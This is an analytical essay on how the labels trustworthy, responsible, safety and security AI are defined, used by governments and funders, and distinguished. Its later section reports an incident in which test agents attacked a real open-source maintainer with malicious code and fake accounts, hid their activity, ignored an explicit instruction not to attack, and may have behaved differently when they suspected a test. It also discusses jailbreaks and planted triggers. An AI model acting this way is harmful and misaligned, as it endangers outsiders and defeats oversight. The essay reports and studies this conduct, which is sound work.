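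The European and American lists were also never only about machines. The European guidelines state in their glossary that trust is not usually a property of machines, and they extend it to the people and processes involved in a system's life. NIST similarly calls trustworthiness a social concept and ties it to how organisations behave. On this view, a face-recognition system that works perfectly for a secret police force is not trustworthy AI, because its use is neither lawful nor ethical. Testing the model alone won't reveal this, so somebody has to examine how the system is used.

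This reply also makes the label less precise. IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, compared a number of AI guidelines and found that they disagree about who is meant to trust, with answers including society as a whole and a company's customers. They also disagree about whom or what to trust, and some name developers and designers. A research group could improve a model's reliability without giving anyone a reason to trust the company that sells it.

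### Metzinger's complaint about the process

Metzinger was at least as unhappy with how the guidelines came about. He called trustworthy AI a marketing story that industry had invented, and said its real purpose was to develop future markets, with ethical debates serving as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy. He said the guidelines were deliberately vague and ignored long-term risks.

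Metzinger's task was to help draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. He reports that the group's chair asked him to drop the phrase "non-negotiable", and that industry representatives then pressed to have "red lines" removed altogether. The published guidelines instead discuss autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens as "critical concerns". Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on text that was left out of the final version, shared his disappointment and repeated his charge that industry organises ethical debates "to buy time".

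In February 2020, the Commission published its plans for regulating AI. Metzinger then wrote *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* with Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology in Vienna who had also been a member of the group. It asks whether the group's ethicists had been a fig leaf. The English version, *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, accuses the Commission of failing to listen to its own experts.

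Later events partly support the critics. The AI Act banned some forms of social scoring, which restored one of the lost red lines and made violations punishable by fines. This counts against the idea that the guidelines were only decoration. But the ban did not take effect until February 2025, almost six years after the guidelines, so companies gained time, whether or not anyone had planned it. Autonomous weapons remain outside the Act, which does not apply to military systems.

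Metzinger still called the basic European idea exactly right in an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine about universities. He said that Europe had already lost to the United States and China in some areas of technology, and that ethically trustworthy products might help it compete. He suggested combining "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" with the EU's climate policy. This is close to the marketing story he had attacked two years earlier, but he wanted the products to be ethical in practice.

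### What the label tells funders and peers

A group that says it works on trustworthy AI is claiming an interest in several properties without saying which ones. Peers will want to know what the group measures and what it gives up when two properties conflict. A group that studies only robustness to stickers can use the label honestly, since robustness is on both lists, but readers may expect fairness or privacy too.

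The label "trustworthy AI" also suggests that the work could help an organization comply with a rule or follow a framework. A bank that has to explain its use of AI to a regulator can match a paper on bias to a line in NIST's framework or a duty in the AI Act. It would have more trouble doing this with a paper on instrumental convergence.

Third, the label signals that governments find the group's vocabulary acceptable. Trump's first administration issued an order on "trustworthy" AI in federal agencies in December 2020, Biden's order of October 2023 was about "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and NIST was still using the word under Trump in 2026. Few terms in American AI policy have lasted as well. Funders outside government also use it, including Schmidt Sciences for one of its programmes, and Georgetown University's CSET has counted trustworthy-AI keywords in research papers. The word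 has probably survived partly because an administration can keep it while changing the list of qualities it covers, which makes it a poor guide to what officials will fund next.

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) shows how broad the label can be. NSF and NIST backed it with $20 million in 2023. The University of Maryland leads it, with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell. At its launch, the institute said that technological innovation had mostly driven AI until then, and that it wanted ethics, human rights and the views of marginalised communities to drive it instead.

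Its founders divided the research into four parts. Katie Shilton, who studies ethics in technology design, would involve affected communities in designing AI systems. Tom Goldstein, known for work on attacks against machine-learning models, would lead the development of algorithms that reflect those communities' values. David Broniatowski would study how people make sense of AI systems, and Susan Ariel Aaronson would study how the public can take part in governing them.

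Broniatowski's part comes closest to answering the philosophers, because it examines when a system's reliability and fairness lead people to trust it appropriately. People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. NIST's characteristics describe only what would make a system worth trusting, so researchers have to study its users to find out whether they trust it as much as it deserves.

The White House has told NIST to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, so the institute would probably find it harder today to present its mission statement to its government funders than to present Goldstein's research on attacks.

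## Responsible AI as the conduct of organisations

In responsible AI, the responsibility belongs to the people and institutions that build or use AI, much as people might blame a fall from a ladder on the company that made it or the manager who left it on ice, but not on the ladder. The term covers their duties and the practices they adopt to meet them. Those practices are meant to achieve safety, security and the other items on the European and American lists.

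The phrase "responsible AI" is misleading because it grammatically makes the AI responsible, rather than the organisations that develop and use it. In *What is the Difference Between AI Ethics, Responsible AI, and Trustworthy AI?* (Lynch, 2022), the philosopher Cansu Canca calls it shorthand for "responsible development and use of AI". Her colleague Ricardo Baeza-Yates accepts the word "responsible" because the law already treats institutions as capable of responsibility. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also defines responsible AI as a set of practices and governance mechanisms. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), however, applies the word to the systems themselves. In *Organization*, a page on its website, it promises to make them "secure and responsible", which does not specify who is accountable for them.

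### How researchers study conduct

Suppose a car maker plans to sell a car that relies on the stop-sign classifier. A responsible AI group would study the decisions behind the sale. It would ask whether the company wrote an impact assessment covering everyone the car could hurt, including pedestrians who never chose to rely on it, and whether the engineers documented the failures they knew about, so that an investigator could later reconstruct what they knew. It would also ask whether an auditor from outside the team has compared the records with what people did, and whether a named manager can stop the sale.

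Stanford HAI gives the example of an online platform that names an owner for a high-risk recommendation system, records who may approve new versions, and has procedures for investigating incidents and compensating users. GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, has a framework of practices for responsible AI use, covering design through continuous monitoring.

Most of the evidence consists of documents and interviews, which are easy to misread. If the car maker produces 200 completed impact assessments, none of which changed a product, all 200 products may have been harmless, or staff may fill in the form after the real decision. To find out which, a researcher would have to talk to the staff or find a project that the company should have stopped. Good conduct by the company also doesn't prove that the car stops at stop signs, so somebody still has to test the car.

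### From responsible innovation to company offices

The interest in conduct owes a lot to responsible innovation, an approach to science policy that spread in Europe in the early 2010s. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten described four parts of it in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013): anticipating consequences, reflecting on one's own assumptions, including the public, and changing course in response. They drew on a British geoengineering project that planned to spray water from a balloon one kilometre up. The funders made the trial conditional on a review by an independent panel, and the researchers later cancelled the trial.

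A British research council adopted a version of these ideas in 2013. Ten years later UKRI, the national funding body, gave £31 million to a consortium, now called Responsible AI UK, led by the University of Southampton. A smaller arts and humanities programme, Bridging Responsible AI Divides, has funding into 2028, so the label still has official support in Britain.

Microsoft opened an Office of Responsible AI in 2019, and its internal standard requires product teams to complete impact assessments. Microsoft and Google were both still publishing annual responsible AI reports in 2025. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023 and moved most of its staff to generative AI work.

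### Two definitions at the Pentagon

In 2020 the US Defense Department became the first military to adopt ethical principles for AI, according to CDAO's *Responsible AI*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the five principles as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, but considers them insufficient to guide practice. The Department of Defense (2021) applied the word "responsible" to conduct in a May 2021 memo, which called for "responsible behavior, processes, and outcomes", including the protection of privacy and civil liberties.

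On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs what the administration now calls the Department of War, issued a strategy with a section on "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'". In it the Department of War (2026) rejected models with ideological "tuning" and models whose makers' usage policies might limit lawful military applications. The strategy gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth then defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" governing the department, and said that the days of "equitable AI" were gone.

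The older definition committed the department to ethical principles as well as the law, while the new one requires truthful models, security and legality. The new definition also works against limits set by other organisations. An AI company that forbids some military uses of its model might call that policy responsible AI, but the Department of the Air Force (2026) now gives priority to vendors without such restrictions, so that US law governs rather than "arbitrary private-sector policy". A serious argument for this is that elected lawmakers have a better claim than a company to decide what the military may do, but the argument depends on lawmakers having considered the use in question.

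The old definition is also still in use. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy omits the ethical principles but does not explicitly withdraw the department's preference for meaningful human control over autonomy in war. Commanders could therefore interpret that preference differently or ignore it. In October, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* still defined Responsible AI as the department's way of putting its ethical principles into practice, and listed the January changes as the latest stage in its development.

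By late November the CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website named only two officials, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven, the department's main AI platform for command and control. The missing names matter more than the office's new title if responsible AI means that somebody answers for a system.

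### Andrew Ng's case against "AI safety"

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, wants people to say "responsible AI" in place of "AI safety". Ng (2025), in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, makes an argument with five main steps:

1. Some applications of AI are harmful, such as sexual deepfakes of real people, and society should stamp them out.
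2. AI is a general-purpose technology, like a laptop. It is neither safe nor unsafe until someone uses it for something.
3. Other products can be unsafe because of how they are built. A bad aeroplane is likely to have an accident even with a skilled, attentive pilot.
4. "AI safety" presupposes that AI is like the aeroplane, because it suggests that the technology itself can be unsafe.
5. "Responsible AI" puts the duty on people, who should avoid building harmful applications and discourage harmful uses of good ones.

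Ng thinks language shapes thought, so changing the words would lead to better decisions. He also believes the 2023 AI Safety Summit slowed European AI without making anyone safer, but his letter gives no evidence for this.

The second step is right in many cases. The same chatbot can help a student write an essay or a criminal write a scam, and nobody can tell which it will do by examining the chatbot. Safety engineers would largely agree, since Habli's definition is about harm caused by the *use* of AI. Ng's complaint in the fourth step therefore applies mainly to people who assess a model before anyone has chosen a use for it, not to engineering safety.

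The laptop example is weaker than it looks, because a general-purpose product can itself be dangerously faulty. In 2006 Dell recalled about four million laptop batteries because they could catch fire, whatever the owner was using the laptop for. Ng's own list of harmful applications includes "potentially unsafe medical diagnoses", which a hospital could get from a poor model while using it as intended.

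### An agent that nobody told to do harm

AI agents are a harder test of the argument. For example, a company might ask an agent to reduce its cloud storage bill, and the agent might delete the customers' backups. This use of the agent is legitimate, but nobody wanted the result.

Ng could reply that the company should never have let an agent delete backups, and that will often be the right lesson. In the AISI test that went wrong in July 2026, the staff were about as close to Ng's skilled pilot as an AI operator gets, and they had not authorised what the agents did. But they had turned off the agents' safeguards, which made the test unlike normal use, so the incident doesn't settle the matter.

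A comparison between models would be more informative. Suppose 50 careful companies give agents the same task and permissions. If agents built on one model keep deleting backups and agents built on another almost never do, the difference lies in the models. Air-accident investigators reason similarly when one type of aircraft crashes with several different airlines.

The second step of Ng's argument therefore fails as a general rule, because some harm depends on how developers built the model. The fifth step still holds, because someone has to decide what an agent may access, watch what it does and compensate the customers, and calling the problem "safety" doesn't settle who that is. Stanford HAI notes that it is still unclear whether AI developers or their customers should be accountable. In a 2025 survey of business leaders it ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 44% considered autonomous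 or unintended actions by AI a relevant risk, but only 29% said their organisations were actively reducing it.

### Companies that grade themselves

Other critics think the term "responsible AI" is too favourable to companies. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at MIT's Media Lab, argued in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) that technology companies promoted voluntary principles and "responsible practices" to avoid binding laws. Organisations can also change the duties they set for themselves. Hegseth's new definition took effect "immediately", and in February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons, at the same time as it published its latest responsible AI report.

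Organisations also often assess their own conduct. In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, companies averaged 2.3 on a four-level scale of responsible AI maturity, based on what their own leaders reported. These self-assessments are not always favourable. Among organisations that had AI incidents, the share rating their response "excellent" fell from 28% in 2024 to 18% in 2025. Stanford HAI also compared seven leading models and found that only the developer of Claude Opus 4.5 had reported results on more than two of the selected responsible AI benchmarks. Developers run internal tests but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

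A written promise gives outsiders something to check. The Pentagon had guidelines for responsible AI, so Eisner (2026) could report, in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, that military AI projects had strayed from them. Some duties also come from the law. Of the organisations surveyed, 60% named the EU's data-protection law as an influence on their responsible AI decisions, and 43% named the AI Act.

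This reply works best when the outsider has access. GAO examined the Pentagon's practices at the request of a Senate committee, but it could still only recommend changes, such as defining who does what in the forum meant to resolve responsible AI problems. A university group studying a company usually has no legislative backing and no right to see the files, so it may have to accept the company's terms to get access.

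### What Stanford counts as responsible AI

Stanford HAI counted 1,521 responsible AI papers at six leading AI conferences in 2025, 19% more than the year before. The largest category was "security and safety", with 641 papers (42%), followed by fairness and bias with 462, transparency and explainability with 405, and privacy and data governance with 248. Some papers were in more than one category. Security and safety added the most papers, and Stanford HAI calls it the fastest-growing area, but privacy and data governance grew faster in percentage terms, by 33% compared with 23%.

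The researchers found the papers by searching for keywords, so the total measures interest in certain topics, not how many people use the label. It could easily include papers by a team that attacks language models and calls its work security. Stanford HAI's own framework has a separate layer for governance, accountability and enforcement, but none of the four categories of papers corresponds to that layer, so the count might leave out a study of who at a bank can veto a credit model.

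The survey comes closer to measuring conduct. The share of organisations with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11% in a year, and 5% had no department in charge of AI governance. When business leaders chose the AI risks relevant to them, 74% included inaccuracy, 72% cybersecurity and 63% regulatory compliance. Only 30% included equity and fairness, and 7% included physical safety, the safety engineer's main concern. Most of these companies probably use AI in offices, where it poses little physical danger.

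### What the label tells peers

Researchers in fairness, law and social science are likely to feel welcome in a group labelled "responsible AI". In Stanford HAI's count, 67% of papers at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, were about responsible AI, compared with about 8% at the four general AI conferences. A fairness researcher will expect a group with this label to ask who is harmed by a system's errors. A lawyer will look for a person or company that could be liable, and a sociologist will want to know how the group got access to the organisation it studies. A security researcher may not expect any of the group's work to involve an attacker.

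The Institute for Experiential AI at Northeastern University, where Canca and Baeza-Yates worked when Lynch interviewed them, is organised around this idea of conduct. Its AI Ethics Advisory Board has members from industry, universities and government, and advises organisations on request. Canca says philosophers there work with developers and designers to find ethical risks while a product is still being developed. The institute therefore sees decisions that outsiders rarely see. It also invites organisations that need responsible AI expertise to get in touch, so peers reading its research on a company would want to know whether that company was a client and whether it could stop publication.

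## Where safety ends and security begins

Many researchers use intent to separate safety from security. Under this intent rule, safety deals with harm that nobody intended and security deals with deliberate attacks. Habli's split between accidents and malicious harm is one version of it.

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), Lin, Sun and Shroff, computer scientists from Ohio State University, define AI safety as the property of an AI system "to avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes" to people, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as the property of staying resilient against "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", so that the system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability.

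A message that Alice sends to Bob illustrates the difference between safety and security. Noise on the line might corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the message using a public method. Bob repeats the calculation on the message he receives. If his result differs from Alice's, something has changed on the way. But a checksum won't stop Eve, a forger, because she can write a new message, calculate its checksum and send both. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she calculates from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob have.

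A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a message thoroughly scrambled by noise has roughly a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing Bob's check, while Eve's forgery passes every time. If Alice switches to a good authentication code of the same length, Eve has to guess it, and each guess has about the same chance of being right as the scrambled message had of passing.

Good security doesn't remove the need for separate work on safety. The authentication code catches both noise and forgery, but not mistakes in the original message. If Alice is a doctor and writes down the wrong dose, the message will still pass Bob's check because it arrived as she wrote it.

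### The direction of the harm

Engineers of critical systems also distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm. A safety problem is a system harming its surroundings, and a security problem is the surroundings harming the system. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), a paper on Chinese technical vocabulary, credits this concise version to Bloomfield and Rushby and adds that it is not a complete definition. For example, a flood that ruins a data centre would count as a security problem even though nobody attacked it.

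*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this result by limiting security to protection against harm and exploitation by "malicious external actors". Intent matters again, but only for security. The paper's definitions also allow one event to be both a safety problem and a security problem. If someone hijacks a car's software and the car hits a pedestrian, the hijacking is a security failure and the collision is a safety failure.

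Qi and colleagues found that AI researchers don't agree on definitions. Some treat security problems as part of safety, others treat safety as part of security, and Khlaaf separates both from alignment. The confusion is older than today's AI. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) reviewed how people used "safety" and "security" in work on critical infrastructure, and found inconsistent and overlapping definitions across power grids, nuclear power and telecommunications.

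Qi and colleagues want anyone who manages AI risks to cover both safety and security explicitly, however they define the terms. They worry, for instance, that academics will campaign for "AI safety" rules, assuming that these include defence against attackers, and that policymakers used to a narrower meaning will leave that defence out.

The table applies the intent rule and Qi and colleagues' version of the direction rule to five cases, three of which have two variants.

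| Case | By intent | By direction |
|---|---|---|
| Snow hides a road sign | Safety | Safety |
| An attacker hides the sign with stickers | Security | Security, and safety if the car crashes |
| A curious user jailbreaks a chatbot | Unclear | Security |
| A criminal jailbreaks it | Security | Security, and safety if someone gets hurt |
| A supplier plants a hidden trigger in a model | Security | Security, and safety if the trigger causes harm |
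| The model learns the same trigger by accident | Safety | Safety |
| A medical model makes more errors for one group | Safety | Safety |
| An AI agent attacks a third party unprompted | Safety, because no person planned an attack | Safety for the agent's operator, security for the third party |

### Snow, stickers and a concert flyer

Snow on a road sign is easy to distinguish from an attacker's stickers, but some cases are harder to classify. A teenager might paste a concert flyer over part of a stop sign without thinking about self-driving cars. If a car then crashes, the teenager meant to cover the sign but not to cause the crash. The car's camera records a partly covered sign whether or not anyone intended a crash, so the manufacturer may never find out whether it was an attack.

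Some defences help against both attacks and accidental failures. Qi and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Dietterich's finding that a defence for image classifiers still gave substantial protection against ordinary image corruption after attackers had learned to bypass it. A security reviewer could reasonably call that defence broken, but a car maker worried about bad weather might still want it and would be wrong to discard it for that reason alone.

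### A trigger that somebody may have planted

Suppose a car maker buys a sign classifier that reads any stop sign with a small yellow tag as a speed-limit sign. Someone at the supplier may have poisoned the training data with doctored photographs, or the photographs may have come from a town where road crews put yellow tags on speed-limit signs but never on stop signs. Either cause could produce a classifier with exactly the same weights.

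To decide whether the trigger is a safety or security problem under the intent rule, the car maker would have to find out where the photographs came from and who handled them, because no test of the classifier can settle the question.

Whether the trigger was accidental or planted would affect what the company does next. An accidental trigger will cause errors about as often as yellow tags turn up on stop signs, which the company can estimate by surveying signs. A planted one will cause errors where and when the attacker chooses, and the same supplier may have planted others. But attackers can also use an accidental trigger once a researcher publishes it, since anyone can buy yellow tags. Lin and colleagues make the same point about predictable biases, which begin as safety flaws that an attacker can then exploit.

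### Who typed the jailbreak?

A bored student and a criminal can type the same jailbreak into a chatbot and get the same answer. The criminal's jailbreak is a security problem under either rule. The student wants to get round the guardrails that make the model refuse harmful requests, but doesn't want to hurt anyone. Qi and colleagues describe cases like the student's as a grey area and give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that went wrong in 2016 after members of the public provoked it.

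Qi and colleagues also suggest treating the guardrail itself as the thing to protect, so that jailbreaks can be studied without knowing the user's motives. Critics of jailbreak research had argued that a jailbroken model's advice on building a bomb was too naive to be dangerous. They reply that the attack still broke a property the developer meant the system to have, and that the same weakness will matter more in a more capable model. Their reply looks stronger now than in 2024, since models can break into simulated company networks without help.

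Motives may matter more in court. Qi and colleagues write that under American law, a company that released a model with no guardrails could be liable for the harm that followed. If the company had followed best practice and a user bypassed the guardrails anyway, the user's act might break the legal link between the company and the harm. But there is no settled best practice for stopping such attacks, so it is hard to say what a reasonable company would have done.

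Lin and colleagues' definitions of safety and security leave out some deliberate misuse. Suppose a criminal downloads a model that was never trained to refuse, uses it to write ransomware and attacks a school with the result. This doesn't fit their definition of safety, because he intended the harm, or their definition of security, because he didn't attack the model. Elsewhere in the paper they sensibly assign deliberate misuse to security, but a reader couldn't infer that from the two definitions alone. Under the direction rule, it is a safety problem because the system's output harms people outside it. The British government would call it security, in the national-security sense.

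### A medical model that errs more for one group

Biased medical AI is a safety problem under both rules. Lin and colleagues use it as their example of a system that can be secure against data breaches but still unsafe. If an attacker had corrupted the training data to skew the diagnoses, it would also be a security problem.

A safety team might miss a difference in error rates between groups of people. In an invented example, a model looks for a disease in 10,000 patients who all have it, 9,000 from a larger group and 1,000 from a smaller one. It misses 5% of cases in the larger group and 15% in the smaller, which is 450 plus 150 missed cases, or 6% overall. A safety team that had set a limit of 7% for the whole population would approve the model without noticing the difference, unless someone had asked for each group's results separately. People who work on fairness routinely ask for these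 results, and NIST's list has a separate entry for fairness.

The word "unintended" also covers harm that people foresee. If the hospital sees these figures and keeps using the model, it knows to expect the 100 extra missed cases in the smaller group. These still count as unintended harm because nobody wants them, but most people would judge the hospital much more severely than before it knew.

### An agent with no human attacker

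In the AISI test that went wrong in July 2026, the agents' task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5. In the most serious one, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

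Under the intent rule this was a safety failure, because nobody at AISI or Anthropic wanted an attack or had told the agent to deceive people. But to the maintainer it looked just like a security problem, with a liar trying to get bad code into the project. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, which a hazard like snow doesn't do.

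Under the direction rule, the incident was a safety problem for AISI, because its own system was threatening outsiders, and a security problem for the maintainer, because an outsider was threatening the project. AISI's response had elements of both. It declared a security incident, then examined the agents' behaviour from the perspectives of cybersecurity and alignment.

The intent rule could still work if the model counted as the attacker, but somebody would then have to decide whether the model intended anything. In AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation with simulated tools and examined what the model wrote and did. They edited the summary of the model's earlier work to make it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, on average,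 Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. With 16 edits, it still went ahead with the attack in all 25 replays.

When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the model should have followed such a clear instruction every time.

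Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by stating that the maintainer was a simulated character, frequently with bad arguments. It took signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use these tools. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found in the models' answers supported the conclusion that would let the attack continue. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and think the motivation was probably to complete the task, though they say this is difficult to analyse.

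A person who deceives someone to finish a job has deceived them on purpose, so by the standards people apply to each other, the model's behavior looks a lot like intent. It may not be the same thing, and much of the evidence is the model's own written reasoning and answers, which Järviniemi and colleagues cannot independently verify.

Engineers can avoid the question of intent by asking whether the source of the harm adapts to their defences. Criminals adapt, as Mythos 5 did to some extent, but snow doesn't. Adaptation affects how much anyone can learn from a failure rate. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it didn't, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm or the limits of the task. The 60% therefore partly reflects how difficult the scenarios were, and the rate could be higher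 on a network where attacks are easier.

Unlike a safety engineer testing a relay, someone testing a model can also change the behaviour they are trying to measure, as an inspector can when visiting a dishonest company. Mythos 5.1, a later version, tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3% of runs. But Anthropic's more recent models were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was due to this suspicion.

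People were involved in the July incident too, though none of them was an attacker. AISI's staff had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. One person interviewed by Scientific American argued that agents are "created by humans and they're tasked by humans", so people have to take responsibility for what agents do. This is a good answer to who should pay for the damage, but an engineer still needs to know whether to prepare for accidents or for something that will look for a way round the defences.

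AISI (2026) has since said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, just as a security engineer would plan for a dishonest employee. It has also investigated why the model behaved as it did. A case outside the laboratory suggests that other people will need to do both. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, after the maintainer rejected its code.

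### One word for both

Chinese engineers usually call all of these cases problems of *anquan* (安全), a word that covers both safety and security. Zhao, of Wuhan University, thinks this makes some risks easier to miss, and gives the example of a self-driving car whose safety case claims that the makers have dealt with every hazardous scenario they identified. An attacker who gets past the signature check on software updates could install one that changes a threshold in the car's perception system, which would make the claim false. But if the documents describe both the claim and the attack as matters of *anquan*, reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis was complete, and not think to ask for a threat model or evidence that the signature check works.

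Some ideas are hard to express in Chinese, which uses *anquan* for both safety and security. "Security-informed safety" means taking possible attacks into account when arguing that a system is safe, but a literal translation would be something like "safety-informed safety". The field's slogan, "if it is not secure, it is not safe", would become "if it is not *anquan*, it is not *anquan*".

Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and translating security as *anbao* (安保), which Chinese speakers already use for protecting people and institutions. Laws and standards would keep their official names, and new papers could give both the official term and the new one. Zhao thinks the strongest objection is that the existing usage is already fixed in laws, standards and textbooks, but argues that this makes the change more urgent, because the ambiguity also gets into checklists and databases, where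 nobody can explain which meaning was intended. Zhao responds to the objection that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term by saying that "firewall" and "sandbox" once didn't either.

Zhao's car example is plausible but hypothetical, and the paper doesn't count real reviews that overlooked an attack because of the word. Zhao also accepts that Chinese researchers know the difference between the two ideas. Qi and colleagues found that English speakers, who already have two words, don't agree on what they mean, so a second word would help only if people used it consistently.

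The distinction has mattered in diplomacy. Russian also has a single word for both, *bezopasnost*, and Qi and colleagues describe how this affected American deliberations about sharing nuclear expertise with other countries. Safety techniques were often easier to share than security techniques, because explaining how to guard a weapon could reveal weaknesses in America's own arrangements. American officials therefore had to be precise about which they meant, especially in translation. The Center for AI Policy's advice not to argue over names may be good for naming an institute, but it would be risky for anyone drafting an agreement to share AI safety methods, since the other side might reasonably expect the agreement to include methods for breaking a model's safeguards.

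## What funding calls ask for under each label

Funders have to turn a label into rules about what they will pay for. An applicant who reads only a call's title can misjudge what it funds, because two calls for "safety" may cover different projects, and a funder may change its label while continuing to fund much the same research.

### Schmidt Sciences moves from "safety" to "trustworthy"

In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced the first 27 projects of its $10 million AI Safety Science programme. According to the announcement, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), the researchers would develop ways of testing large language models so that the models are "less likely to cause harm, make errors or be misused".

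Misuse is usually deliberate, so this version of safety was wider than the intent rule allows. One grant went to Zico Kolter for a project that, according to Carnegie Mellon University, looks at when attacks developed for one model also work on others. The project could just as easily have been called AI security. Other recipients included Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the sceptical *AI Snake Oil*, so researchers did not need to share one view of catastrophic risk to get money under the label.

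Schmidt Sciences titled its 2026 call "Science of Trustworthy AI". It offered much larger grants, of up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to $5 million or more in the other. The call has three aims. The first is to characterise and forecast misalignment in frontier systems, the most capable models available. The second is to develop better measurements, along with interventions that change what models learn and not just what they output. The third covers the oversight of systems with superhuman abilities and the risks from interactions among many AI systems. None of the three aims is fairness or privacy, although both appear in the European and American lists of trustworthy properties.

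*The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the Schmidt Sciences research agenda behind the call, explains misalignment in terms of a system's goal, which it defines as whatever the system reliably steers towards in different contexts, whether through planning or a shallow habit. Researchers can therefore study a model's goals without first deciding whether it intends anything. The agenda covers goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation, along with failures of robustness, evaluation and oversight that may not involve a wrong goal.

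Neither the call nor the agenda gives a reason for the new name. On the programme's page, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences says that academics are underused in "trustworthy AI research" and, in the next sentence, that leading companies do most of the "safety research" on the largest models. It seems to use the two terms interchangeably. The page's address still contains "safetyscience".

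Political caution may explain the choice of "trustworthy", which has lasted better than "safety" in Washington. But Schmidt Sciences also managed the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a joint call with a deadline in August 2026, less than three months after that of the trustworthy AI call. Its partner may have chosen the title, but Schmidt Sciences would probably have objected if it were determined to avoid "AI safety".

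The research has changed less than the title. The funder dropped the word "safety" in 2026 but gave more space to the concerns most closely associated with it. The 2025 announcement was mostly about testing language models, although Eric Schmidt mentioned the risk that AI would act against human values. The 2026 call starts with misalignment and goes on to superhuman systems, both central concerns of catastrophic-risk safety.

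Researchers could also get money for alignment from the British AI Security Institute, which leads the Alignment Project. Schmidt Sciences is a partner in the project, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support it. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the fund would help make AI "more reliable, more trustworthy". An alignment researcher who searched for calls under only one label would have missed some of this money.

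### "Safety" and "security" at Open Philanthropy

In 2025, before it became Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy issued a *Request for Proposals* on "technical AI safety research". It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. The request listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites. Open Philanthropy's main worry was that AI systems might accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. It called this misalignment speculative but thought research on current models could clarify and reduce the risk.

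One of the eight research areas Open Philanthropy favoured was "jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment". Open Philanthropy wrote in its guide to the areas that it was "more interested in safety" than in security for this one. It used "safety" for violations that arise when nobody is trying to make the model misbehave, and "security" for whether an adversary can make the model break its developers' rules. Open Philanthropy was using the intent rule to state a preference about grants, not to define a field.

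For this area, applicants instead had to study "competent" violations, in which a model pursues an undesirable goal effectively, for example by adjusting its plan when something gets in the way. Simple mistakes, misunderstandings and hallucinations did not qualify. The table applies both tests to an invented agent that handles a company's email.

| What the agent does | Competent violation? | Is anyone trying to cause it? | Fit with the 2025 call |
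|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a customer complaint to get more replies to a sales campaign, then makes up evidence when someone questions it | Yes | No | Strongest |
| Plans and sends convincing scam emails after a user jailbreaks it | Yes | Yes | Eligible, but less favoured |
| Sends an invoice to the wrong person with the same name | No | No | Not eligible |
| Stops working when a prankster sends it gibberish | No | Yes | Not eligible |

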